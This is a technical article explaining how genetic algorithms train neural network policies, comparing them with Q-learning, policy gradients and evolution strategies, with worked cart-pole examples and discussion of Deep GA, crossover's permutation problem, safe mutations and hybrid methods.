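# Genetic algorithms for training neural network policies: how they compare with gradient-based learning, and their limits

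## What is a neural network policy, and what ways are there to train one?

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a robot or a program that plays a video game or places bets. When the policy is a neural network, its input is a set of numbers that describe the situation, and its output is an action or a score for each possible action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for good policies by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training changes the network so that the agent collects more reward.

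A genetic algorithm is one way to train a policy. It keeps many networks at once, scores each of them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Most neural networks are instead trained by calculating a gradient, which lists how the score would rise or fall with a small change to each number in the network, and then adjusting all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score.

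### A network that balances a pole

The usual teaching example is cart-pole. A pole is attached to a cart by a hinge with no motor, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart along a track. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from Gymnasium, a standard library of test tasks, describes a version in which the agent receives four numbers at every time step: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right, always with the same force, and earns a reward of 1. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps.

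The smallest network that could balance the pole has four weights, one for each observation. It multiplies each observation by its weight, adds up the products and pushes right if the sum is positive, left if it is not. In a sample start from Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the cart is at 0.012 with velocity −0.010, and the pole is at an angle of 0.023 with angular velocity 0.015. With weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 0.038, so the network pushes the cart right, the direction in which the pole is leaning. With weights of 0, 0, −1 and −1, it pushes the cart left, and the pole falls sooner. The two policies differ only in their weights, and training a network of fixed shape means finding good values for them. Larger networks put layers of hidden units between input and output. For cart-pole, a network with one hidden layer of eight units and two outputs has 58 numbers to set, counting the constant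 that each unit adds to its sum.

A policy like this one is deterministic, meaning the same observation always leads to the same action. A stochastic policy instead outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action according to those probabilities.

The return is the total reward over an episode. In cart-pole, if the pole falls on step 120, the return is 120. This is a realised return, meaning the return from a single run, and it depends partly on chance. In cart-pole, chance enters at the start, when Gymnasium draws each of the four starting numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05. Most other tasks involve chance in many more places. The expected return is the policy's average return over all possible runs. Qian and Yu (2021), in *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that work without gradients, write it as J(θ) = E[R], where θ is all the weights,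 R is the return and E is the average over every source of chance.

Suppose a policy holds the pole up for all 500 steps from half of the possible starts and drops it after 100 steps from the other half. Its expected return is 300, but any single episode returns either 500 or 100. Training aims to raise the expected return, which can't be observed directly and has to be estimated by averaging the returns of individual episodes. A more accurate estimate takes more episodes.

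The maximum score in cart-pole is 500, so a policy that always reaches it cannot improve. Most tasks have no known maximum score, but for some of them researchers can use a mathematical model to prove or predict the best strategy, which serves as a theory benchmark. For example, if a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the benchmark is to stake 20% of current wealth each round, because that share makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

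### Four ways to use the same run

In the run where the pole falls on step 120, the record holds 120 observations, 120 actions and 120 rewards of 1. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) lists three broad families of methods that had worked with large networks by then (Q-learning, policy gradients and evolution strategies) and proposes adding genetic algorithms. Each of these methods would use the record differently.

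Q-learning trains a policy indirectly. Its network estimates, for each action in each situation, the return that would follow if the agent took that action and then acted as well as possible. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, or Q-value, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. The network learns from each step of a run. Suppose the agent pushed right at step 50, the Q-value for that push was 40, and the best Q-value at step 51 was 42. Q-learning usually discounts later rewards, counting them for slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the push is the reward of 1 plus the discounted 42, or about 42.6. The estimate of 40 was too low, so the update raises it part of the way. At step 120, where the run ends, the target is just the reward of 1, so the estimate for that last push comes down. On later passes, the drop spreads to the steps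 before it. DQN, the best-known version for deep networks, reduces these errors by adjusting the weights using backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers to find the slope of an error with respect to every weight.

Policy gradient methods train the policy itself and rely on randomness in its actions. The policy has to be stochastic because, if the network always pushed right in some situation, it could never learn from its runs what pushing left does there. For each of the 120 steps, backpropagation finds the change in the weights that would make the action just taken more likely in that situation. The simplest method then moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the return that followed the action, which is 120 for the first push and 1 for the last. Practical versions first subtract a baseline, roughly the return expected from that point, so that an action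 followed by a lower return than expected becomes less likely.

Evolution strategies (ES) put the randomness in the weights instead. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with one central network and many copies of it, each with its own random noise added to all the weights. Each copy runs for one episode. The run of 120 steps comes from one of these copies, and the method keeps only the number 120 from it. The method then averages the noise patterns, weighting each by its copy's reward, and moves the central network in that direction. Salimans and colleagues test the patterns in mirrored pairs, adding a pattern to the weights in one copy and subtracting it in another. If adding the pattern earned 120 and subtracting it earned 80, the difference of 40 pushes the central network towards that pattern.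 The next round starts from the updated network with fresh noise.

A genetic algorithm (GA) maintains a population of candidate networks instead of averaging results into one central network. It ranks the candidates by a score called fitness, which for a policy is usually the return of one episode or the average return of several. One round of scoring, selecting and producing new networks is a generation. Here the run gives its network a fitness of 120. If 120 ranks near the top, the network becomes a parent, and copies of it with small random changes to the weights (mutations) enter the next generation. Some versions also use crossover, which mixes the weights of two parents. If 120 ranks low, the algorithm discards the network and the run has no further influence, whereas in ES a bad run still contributes to the update by indicating which direction to avoid.

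### Why evolution strategies count as a gradient method

Such and colleagues class ES with Q-learning and policy gradients rather than with GAs, and they are right mathematically, because ES estimates a gradient and follows it. ES does share vocabulary with GAs: Salimans and colleagues also write of mutation, fitness and generations, words that in this branch go back to the work of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in the 1970s.

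A finite difference estimates a slope by measuring a function at two nearby points and dividing the change in its value by the distance between them. Suppose a policy's expected return is 100 when one of its weights is 0.50, and 103 when that weight is 0.51. The slope is then about 300 per unit of weight. Estimating the slope for each weight separately would take at least one extra run for every weight in the network. ES instead changes all the weights together, in random directions, and averages over many directions to estimate all the slopes at once (strictly, the slopes of a slightly smoothed version of the return). Salimans and colleagues point out that if each copy changed only a single weight, ES would be pure finite differences. Like a policy gradient method, ES estimates which direction increases the return and moves the weights a little in that direction, but it does so without backpropagation.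 A GA doesn't estimate a direction. It changes the weights at random to produce children, then selects the ones that score well.

### What the total leaves out

ES and the GA both use only the total reward from a run, while Q-learning and policy gradients use every step. Suppose two cart-pole runs each last 120 steps, but one ends when the cart drifts off the track and the other when the pole topples over. Q-learning and policy gradients learn different things from the two runs, while ES and the GA treat both as a score of 120. Since every reward in cart-pole is 1, the total loses no information about the rewards, but it does not record which push, in which situation, came before the failure. The score applies to the whole network, including its responses to situations that never came up.

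Using only an episode's total reward often wastes information, but using every step has drawbacks too. Q-learning depends on its value estimates, and Qian and Yu note that a more accurate value estimate does not guarantee a better policy. It is also hard to trace a delayed reward back to the action that earned it, which a method that uses only the total does not need to do. Salimans and colleagues list this as an advantage of ES, along with not needing discounting. ES also requires little communication when many machines share the work. Each machine sends the others only one number per episode, because they can all reconstruct one another's noise from random seeds agreed in advance.

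### From sonar to Atari

Genetic algorithms are older than their use on neural networks; John Holland published his first book on them in 1975. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (Montana and Davis, 1989) describes an early attempt to train a network this way. The network sorted pieces of underwater sonar recordings into interesting and uninteresting ones. It had four inputs and 126 weights, and the population was usually 50. Each candidate was a list of real numbers, as in much of the later work. The network was a classifier rather than a policy, so its fitness was the sum of squared errors over 236 labelled examples, with no episodes or rewards. Montana and Davis used a genetic algorithm because gradient search cannot handle an error measure that has no derivative and can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the error although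 a better solution exists elsewhere. Reports from other groups conflicted, which prompted the systematic tests in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training* (1990).

During the 1990s researchers applied the approach to control tasks, where it is easier to score a network's behavior than to supply the correct answers. Training neural networks with evolutionary methods became known as neuroevolution. Experimenters usually fixed the shape of the network beforehand, often with a single hidden layer, and evolved only the weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presented NEAT, a method that evolves the shape too. NEAT starts from minimal networks and adds units and connections by mutation, so the search begins with few weights.

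Crossover also creates a problem that NEAT had to solve. Two networks with the same hidden units in different orders, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, compute the same function, but their child may get C, B, C and lose A. A network with n hidden units has n! such orderings. NEAT gives each new connection a number that marks its historical origin, and uses these numbers to line up the parents before mixing them. It also divides the population into species of similar networks to protect new units, which tend to lower fitness at first and would otherwise disappear before their weights had time to adjust. NEAT was tested on versions of pole balancing.

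By the mid-2010s, Q-learning and policy gradients were training deep networks to play Atari games from pixels. These networks had millions of weights, and many researchers assumed that a simple GA would fail at that size. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied ES to the same games and to simulated robots. Later that year, Such and colleagues at Uber AI Labs wrote that all the recent successes with deep networks, including those of ES, had come from methods that followed a gradient. To test whether a method that didn't follow one could work, they used a deliberately simple GA, with mutation but no crossover, to train a network with more than four million weights.

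## How does a genetic algorithm change the weights, step by step?

Such and colleagues' Deep GA evolves networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their weights.

### One generation of the Deep GA

For the Atari games, a run starts with 1,000 networks that have random weights. The constants that units add to their sums start at zero. Every other weight comes from a normal distribution whose variance is 1 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, so a unit with four inputs gets weights with a standard deviation of 0.5.

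Each network plays one full game, for up to 20,000 frames, and its fitness is the final score. The algorithm sorts the networks by fitness and makes the top 20 the parents of the next generation, a rule called truncation selection. Only the ranking affects selection, so a network that scores ten times as much as the runner-up gets no more children than the runner-up.

To make a child, the algorithm picks one of the 20 parents at random, each with the same chance, and adds noise to all of its weights:

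θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ is the parent's list of weights and θ′ the child's. ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ is the mutation scale, which was 0.002 for Atari. The algorithm makes 1,000 children this way, so each parent has 50 on average.

The algorithm copies the best network, called the elite, unchanged into the next generation alongside the 1,000 children, and discards the other parents. The top score after one game per network may be largely due to luck, so the algorithm plays 30 more games with each of the top ten and picks the one with the highest average as the elite. From the second generation on, the candidates include the previous elite. The extra games add 300 to the 1,000 or so used to score the population, and Such and colleagues count them towards the training budget.

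The cart-pole network with one weight for each observation is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the population is six, the number of parents is two and σ is 0.1. The table shows a first generation with made-up returns, sorted by fitness.

| Network | Position | Velocity | Angle | Angular velocity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | −0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 143 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 131 |
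| C | −0.20 | 0.71 | −0.54 | 0.36 | 41 |
| D | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 27 |
| E | −0.88 | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.47 | 10 |
| F | −0.65 | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.91 | 9 |

The algorithm keeps A and B as parents and discards the other four. To choose the elite, it runs A and B for three more episodes each. Suppose A averages 104 and B averages 169. B becomes the elite and passes into the next generation unchanged, although A scored higher at first.

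The algorithm still needs five children. For the first, it randomly picks B as the parent and draws four random numbers: 0.6, −1.2, 0.3 and 1.5. It multiplies these by 0.1 and adds them to B's weights, which gives a child with weights 0.14, 0.43, 0.49 and 0.98. For the second child, it picks A and draws −0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and −0.2, which gives weights 0.22, −0.38, 0.88 and 0.56. The algorithm makes three more children the same way to complete the generation, then starts scoring again.

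A's negative weight on velocity may be a fault, but the mutation raises it by 0.04 only by chance. Another child of A might get a change of −0.04. If raising the weight helps, the children that get an increase will tend to rank higher and become parents.

In the real runs, each mutation was small. A unit in the first layer of the Atari network takes input from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in four successive frames, or 256 inputs. Its weights therefore start with a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06, and one mutation typically moves a weight by about 3% of that amount. Random steps add up with the square root of their number, so after 1,000 generations a weight would typically have moved by about 0.06 even without selection, as much as its starting size. Such and colleagues tested 36 combinations of settings on six games and used one of them for all 13. For a simulated humanoid robot that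 learns to walk, they used 12,500 children, 625 parents, five episodes per network and a σ of 0.00224, which they lowered to 0.001 after 1,000 generations.

The algorithm has changed little since then. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, still drew parents uniformly, mutated them with Gaussian noise and used no crossover. The main difference is that parents compete with their children for places in the next generation, so a good network can survive as long as it ranks high enough. They rescore the parents every generation to keep the comparison fair when the task changes.

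They also ran into a weakness of selecting by rank. In MountainCar, a test task in which a weak car has to reach a flag on a hill, every policy that never reaches the flag gets the same return of −500. Ranking cannot separate these tied networks, and a child can replace a parent with the same return, so the population drifts apart at random.

### A network stored as a list of seeds

At four bytes per weight, a network with four million weights takes up 16 megabytes, and a population of 1,000 takes up 16 gigabytes. If many machines share the work, a simple implementation has to send that much data between them every generation.

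Such and colleagues store instead the recipe for rebuilding each network. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. One seed therefore fixes a network's random starting weights, and one more seed fixes each mutation since then. If τₙ is the seed of the nth mutation, then

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σε(τₙ)

and the list τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ is enough to reconstruct all the weights. In the cart-pole example, the first child is two seeds long: the seed that produced B and the seed that produced 0.6, −1.2, 0.3 and 1.5. A child of that child would be three seeds long. To save time, the Deep GA looks the noise up in a large table computed in advance, and each seed is a 28-bit number that points into the table.

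The list grows with each generation, but its length doesn't depend on the size of the network. After 500 generations it holds 501 seeds, which take up about 1.8 kilobytes, about 9,000 times less than 16 megabytes. For the final Atari networks, Such and colleagues report compression of 8,000 to 50,000 times. The method works only for networks evolved this way, since a network trained by backpropagation has no such list.

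Storing each network as a list of random seeds made distributed runs practical. A central machine sends the list to a worker, which rebuilds the network, plays the game and returns a score. Evolution strategies (ES) need only one new seed per copy, because every machine already has the same central network. In a genetic algorithm, each network has its own ancestry, so the list must include every seed in that ancestry. Rebuilding a network takes computation, but a worker that still has the parent only needs to add the last mutation.

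A run on one Atari game took about an hour on 720 processor cores. A later version took about four hours on a single desktop with 48 cores and four graphics processors, and Uber released the code so that people without a computing cluster could do the same research. The GA was also slightly faster than ES, because it doesn't have to average thousands of noise patterns, each as long as the list of weights, for every update. It also doesn't need the extra passes through the network that the ES version in Such and colleagues' comparison ran to normalise its signals.

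Every network has exactly one parent, so a whole run forms a family tree, as Ma, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization*. In each generation, the Deep GA extends a few branches and permanently abandons the rest. The paper's method can return to a neglected branch. When choosing which network to mutate next, it favors networks whose best descendant earned a high return and networks the search has rarely tried. In the paper's tests on control tasks, the method's lead over a Deep GA grew as the tasks got harder.

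Crossover would complicate the bookkeeping. To rebuild a child with two parents, a worker would need the histories of both.

### Why a mixture of two networks usually fails

In a classic genetic algorithm, crossover is the main way to explore. If two parents are good at different parts of a task, a child that inherits from both might be good at the whole task. Such and colleagues left crossover out for simplicity, but Ma and colleagues give a stronger reason to omit it: swapping weights between two neural networks can destroy what both have learned.

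A network with two hidden units is enough to show the steps. It controls a variant of cart-pole in which the only input is the pole's angle and the output is the force on the cart, positive for right and negative for left. Each hidden unit multiplies the angle by its own incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products to get the force.

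In parent 1, the first unit responds when the pole leans right and the second when it leans left. Parent 2 has the same two units in the opposite order. Both parents compute the same force and correctly push in the direction of the lean. The table shows three ways of mixing the parents.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Force when the angle is 0.1 | Force when the angle is −0.1 |
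|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Parent 2 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of all weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First unit from parent 1, second from parent 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Incoming weights from parent 1, outgoing from parent 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The child that averages the parents' weights never pushes. The child that takes one unit from each parent pushes twice as hard to the right and never to the left. The child that takes one layer from each parent always pushes the wrong way. Both parents work, and the children fail only because the parents use different units for the same functions.

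NEAT had to solve this problem, which is known as the permutation problem or the competing conventions problem. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) calculates that each solution has (n!)^D equivalent arrangements in a network with D hidden layers of n units. For three layers of 100 units, that is nearly 10^474 arrangements. Gradient methods are not affected because they stay near one arrangement. A GA that uses only mutation is also unaffected, since a mutated child keeps its units in its parent's order.

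To measure the damage, Uriot and Izzo trained 400 networks by gradient descent, from different random starts, to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They then paired the networks and averaged each pair's weights. The parents were right about 40% of the time and the children about 10%, the same as random guessing.

They also tried aligning the parents' units before averaging. They fed both parents the same batch of images, recorded how strongly each unit responded to each image, and matched the units whose responses were correlated. (Montana and Davis had already matched units by their responses in 1989.) They then put one parent's units into the other's order and averaged the weights as before. The children of aligned parents reached about 25%, much better than guessing but still well below either parent, so the order of the units is only part of the problem.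 Two networks trained from different starts may also have learned units that have no counterpart in each other.

How closely two networks are related may matter as much. To compare methods, Nisioti and colleagues averaged the weights of a GA's whole surviving population, which is in effect a crossover between all its members. In most of their tasks the population was a tight cluster of similar networks, and the average scored as well as the best member. In the two tasks where the population had spread over several solutions, one of them MountainCar, the average solved nothing. Crossover between close relatives therefore does little harm, but it also adds little when they are nearly identical.

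Researchers now study alignment mainly as a way to combine trained networks into one. *Model Merging* (2026) describes three ways to find the right order of units. One compares the units' responses to data, another compares their weights directly and needs no data, and the third searches for the order that gives the combined network the lowest error. This work is based on a conjecture that most good solutions would lie in a single smooth valley if their units were in matching order. Averaging the weights of two networks in the same valley often gives a network that performs about as well as they do. These methods mostly align two networks at a time, whereas crossover in a GA would have to align many changing pairs.

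### Mutations scaled to each weight's effect

Mutation can break a network too. If a network has thousands of weights and the algorithm changes all of them at once, its behaviour may change completely. Changing only a few weights at a time is safer, but adjusting them all would take many generations. Some weights also matter more than others, since in a deep network a change near the input passes through all the later layers, while a change near the output passes through few.

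Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, limit how much a mutation changes the network's outputs. While the parent plays its episode, the algorithm records a sample of I observations. The divergence of a mutation δ from a parent with weights w is

D(δ) = (1/I) Σᵢ Σₖ (yₖ(xᵢ; w) − yₖ(xᵢ; w + δ))²

where yₖ(xᵢ; w) is the network's kth output for the ith observation. The simpler of their two approaches picks a random direction for the mutation and then tries different lengths until the divergence hits a target. It needs no new episodes, only some extra passes through the network. But it stretches or shrinks the whole mutation together, so a few very sensitive weights can force all the others to stay nearly still.

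The more effective approach scales the noise separately for each weight. Backpropagation gives the slope of each output with respect to weight j, and the sensitivity sⱼ combines these slopes:

sⱼ = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ| )² )

The algorithm then divides the noise for weight j by its sensitivity, sⱼ. The four-weight cart-pole network outputs a weighted sum of its observations, so the slope with respect to each weight is the observation that the weight multiplies. If the cart's velocity averages 0.4 in size over an episode and the pole's angle averages 0.05, those are the sensitivities of the two weights. The weight on the angle then gets eight times as much noise as the weight on velocity, so the noise on each has about the same effect on the output.

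This calculation doesn't use reward. The slopes measure how much the outputs change, so selection is still needed to identify which changes are good. The method requires a differentiable network but not a differentiable task or score.

Lehman and colleagues tested three ways to calculate this sensitivity. The first uses the formula above, which requires a separate backward pass for every recorded observation. The second takes less computation but adds up the slopes without taking their absolute values, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. The third uses second-order information. Their GA had no crossover, and they tuned mutation strength separately for every method, including the ordinary noise used for comparison.

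In a maze task with a 16-layer network, only the first version found a solution in all 20 runs, and the lower-compute version did no better than ordinary mutation. But with much larger networks in the same maze, of up to 101 layers or about a million weights, the lower-compute version solved the task more often than both ordinary mutation and the second-order version. These two sensitivity methods also beat ordinary mutation in two mazes that the network saw only as pixels. Lehman and colleagues could not explain why one version suits a task better than another. Scaling mutations by sensitivity made it possible to evolve much deeper networks than before, though it required some backpropagation.

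### Merging behaviour instead of weights

In *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation*, Gangwani and Peng (2017) avoid the permutation problem with Genetic Policy Optimization (GPO), which combines the parents' behavior rather than their weights.

GPO first trains a small network to decide, for each situation, which of the two parents to follow, using the 60% of the parents' runs with the highest returns. The two parents and this selector together make a good but bulky policy. GPO then trains a new network of the ordinary size, the child, to imitate this combined policy, which is called distillation. The child also acts in the task, and the combined policy supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, so the child learns to handle the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The order of the parents' units makes no difference, because the child doesn't inherit their weights.

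In each round, GPO mutates every policy by training it for a few iterations with a policy gradient method, rather than by changing its weights at random. The method is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy's actions. Policies that behave similarly share their data for these updates. GPO then selects the pairs of policies with the highest combined return and merges each pair.

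Gangwani and Peng tested GPO on nine simulated locomotion and balancing tasks. It used eight policies and 12 rounds, with 8 million time steps in total. They compared it with two ways of using PPO for the same number of steps. One was eight separate runs, of which they kept the best policy, and the other was a single run with eight times as much data per update. GPO had the highest average return on six of the nine tasks. In Walker2d, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, it reached 1,465, against 810 for the single run and 541 for the best of the separate runs. In Hopper, a one-legged version, the single run scored slightly higher, at 923 to GPO's 903. GPO also took longer, at about 80 minutes for Walker2d against 47 for the single run.

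In GPO, every change to a weight comes from backpropagation, either in PPO or in the distillation used for crossover. Selection and crossover determine what the policies learn from. Gangwani and Peng measured their contribution by removing parts of the method and scoring each reduced version as a share of the full GPO score, averaged over Walker2d and the four-legged Ant task. Separate PPO runs reached 0.33, and adding selection and crossover raised that to 0.50. Sharing data between similar policies, without selection or crossover, reached 0.83. Data sharing improves the gradient estimate, so its contribution counts as gradient-based learning. On these numbers, selection and crossover contributed about a sixth of the full score, with or without data sharing. This may slightly understate the role of selection, because the reduced versions still copied the stronger parent of each pair.

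### Two methods called Evolutionary Policy Optimization

Two groups published hybrid methods under the same name in 2025. In *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the GA to a very small part of the policy, a short list of numbers called a "gene". Each agent has its own gene, but all the agents, usually 64, share one network. The network receives the gene along with the observation, so the same weights produce different behaviour for different agents.

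PPO trains both the shared network and the genes, while the GA changes only the genes. The GA keeps the best agents, averages the genes of two agents to make a new one, and adds Gaussian noise. Averaging is safe here because all the genes feed into the same network, so each position in the list of genes plays the same role for every agent. The GA runs only when the gap between the best and worst agents' scores is large compared with the median score, because early in training nearly all the scores are close to zero and ranking them would be meaningless. One agent, the master, learns from the experience of all the others, with a correction for the differences between their behavior and its own.

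The tests used 24,576 simulations in parallel, in which robot arms with hands picked up, turned and passed objects. The scores are successes per episode, after 10 billion time steps except where noted. The closest rival was SAPG, which also pools the experience of several agents but has no genetic step.

| Task | PPO | SAPG | With the GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, moving a cube to a target (5 billion steps) | 0.1 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
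| One arm, turning an object to a given position | 1.2 | 26.2 | 36.7 |
| Two arms, moving a cube to a distant target | 0.3 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| Two arms, turning an object to a given position | 0.7 | 2.2 | 35.8 |

The GA made almost no difference on the easiest task, but on the two-arm task the policies learned with it and mostly failed without it. SAPG had only six agents in the main comparison, so the gap could have come from the larger population in Wang and colleagues' method. They checked this by removing the GA from their method, which turns it into SAPG, and found that a larger population then did not help on the harder tasks.

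The contributions of the GA and the gradient are hard to separate here, unlike in GPO. Without the gradient, the shared weights would stay at their random starting values, and no choice of genes would make up for that. The GA replaces agents that produce poor data with variations on the better ones, which changes the data used to compute the gradient.

Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, evolve complete networks. Their method trains one network with PPO for 30,000 steps and copies it to start a population of eight agents. In each generation, the best three survive. A child's weights are an average of two parents' weights, weighted toward the fitter parent. The child then has a 30% chance of having random noise added to its weights; otherwise it trains with PPO for 500 more steps. Averaging whole networks normally runs into the permutation problem,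 where equivalent units are in different positions in each network. But these networks all descend from one trained network, so their units should still be in the same order.

Mustafaoglu and colleagues also ran the evolutionary part alone, which most directly shows how much the gradient contributes. In the Atari game Breakout, after two hours of training on one graphics processor, the hybrid averaged 3.15 points and PPO alone 3.02, a difference well within the spread between episodes. Without the initial PPO training, the hybrid scored 2.55. Evolution without any PPO scored 0.40, although it used 1.92 million samples and the hybrid used 0.82 million. The hybrid needed 27% fewer samples than PPO to reach a similar score. The runs were very short compared with the billion frames that the Deep GA used per game, so they show only how fast each method learns at the start.

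## Does a non-differentiable objective rule out gradients?

Policy gradients and evolution strategies (ES) can both learn from scores such as a win, a count of points or a trading profit. They estimate the slope of the average score, which usually exists even when the score of a single run has no useful slope. Montana and Davis chose a genetic algorithm (GA) partly because gradient search needs a derivative, and that reasoning can still mislead people into thinking evolution is the only option for such scores.

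### Why a single run has no useful slope

Backpropagating through a return requires a derivative for every link between the weights and the score: from weights to action, from action to the next situation, and from there to the reward. In cart-pole, the first link has no useful derivative because the action is either a push left or a push right. In the sample start, the network with weights 0, 0, 1 and 1 computes a sum of 0.038 and pushes right. If the weight on the angle rises from 1 to 1.1, the sum becomes 0.040 and the network still pushes right. Unless the change flips a later push, the whole run and its return stay the same. A larger change may flip a push, and the return may then jump from 120 to 135. A plot of the return against the weight is a staircase, with a slope that is zero on every step and undefined at the edges.

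In other tasks, the chain of derivatives breaks at a different point. A game that ends in a win or a loss has only two possible scores. An Atari emulator outputs the next screen and the points but no derivatives. Nobody has exact equations for a real robot or a real market.

Averaging over random noise can turn a step function into a smooth one. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) show this for a single step in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* Suppose the score is 1 if a weight θ is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to θ before scoring, the average score is the probability that θ plus the noise is at least zero. This probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ increases. At θ = 0, the average is 0.5 and its slope is about 0.40.

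However, the slope of each individual score is still 0, so the average of the slopes is 0 no matter how many samples are taken. Only the slope of the average score is useful for learning, and here it differs from the average of the slopes.

### Random actions: the policy-gradient estimator

Let τ stand for a complete run, with all its situations and actions. R(τ) is its return and pθ(τ) is its probability when the policy has weights θ. The expected return, which Qian and Yu also write out as an integral over all runs, is

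J(θ) = ∫ pθ(τ) R(τ) dτ

The weights appear only in the probability. Changing them does not change what a given run is worth, only how often that run happens. Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, ∇pθ equals pθ ∇log pθ, and therefore

∇J(θ) = ∫ ∇pθ(τ) R(τ) dτ = E[R(τ) ∇log pθ(τ)]

The probability of a run is a product of the probability of the start, the probabilities with which the environment moves from one situation to the next, and the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions taken. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The rest have a derivative of zero, which leaves

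∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log πθ(aₜ|sₜ)]

where πθ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. This is the REINFORCE estimator. Backpropagation runs only through the policy network. The return enters as a plain number, and the agent doesn't need to know how the environment works.

We can check the formula on a policy that makes one decision. Suppose it pushes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the return is 1 for right and 0 for left. The expected return is p, and its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0. The slope of log p at θ = 0 is 0.5. Half of the runs push right and contribute 1 × 0.5, and the other half contribute 0, so the average is 0.25, which matches the slope of the expected return.

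Subtracting a baseline from the return leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log pθ is zero. It can also make the estimate much less noisy. With a baseline of 0.5, a push to the right contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and a push to the left contributes −0.5 × −0.5, so every run gives exactly 0.25.

Suh and colleagues prove that the estimator is correct on average even when the physics or costs are discontinuous, as long as the policy is differentiable and the actions carry normally distributed noise. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, therefore overgeneralize when they write that policy gradient methods assume an environment that is differentiable with respect to actions. Some methods do need this, such as the deterministic policy gradient, which uses no randomness in the actions and multiplies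 the slope of the policy by the slope of the payoff with respect to the action. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) notes that auctions commonly violate this method's conditions.

### Random weights: the ES estimator

Let F(θ) be the return of a run with weights θ. ES maximises the average return of noisy copies of the network,

J̃(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

with σ and ε as in the Deep GA's mutations. The weights of a copy, x = θ + σε, follow a normal distribution centred on θ, so the logarithm trick works again with x in place of the run τ. The log of the normal density is −|x − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Hence

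∇J̃(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) ε] / σ

In practice ES averages F(θ + σε)ε over the copies it has run and divides by σ. This requires no derivative of the score or the network, so the network can even contain hard thresholds.

We can check this with the step-shaped score. At θ = 0 and σ = 1, half of the copies have positive noise, which averages 0.80, and score 1. The other half score 0. The average of score times noise is therefore 0.40, which is the slope of the average score, while the average of the individual slopes is 0.

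The estimate from one mirrored pair is the difference between the two scores, times ε, divided by 2σ. *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games* (Li and Wellman, 2021) uses this version, which has the same average as the unpaired estimate. For example, adding the noise pattern might give a score of 120 and subtracting it a score of 80. If σ is 0.1 and the pattern changed one weight by 0.5σ, the estimated slope for that weight is 40 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 100.

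Policy gradients sample new noise at every step, while ES samples it once per episode. Suh and colleagues derive an upper limit on the variance of the policy-gradient estimate, and this limit grows with the number of steps times the number of action dimensions. Martínez and colleagues note that the variance of the ES estimate does not depend on episode length, though ES has its own drawback, which grows with the number of weights.

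### Three different objectives

Policy gradients, ES and a GA can all train the same network on the same non-differentiable score, but they optimize slightly different objectives.

| Method | What it improves | What must have a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the score | The return itself | Policy, environment and reward |
| Policy gradient | Average return of a policy with random actions | The policy's action probabilities |
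| ES | Average return of copies with random weights | Nothing |
| GA with truncation selection | The top of a ranking of sampled scores | Nothing |

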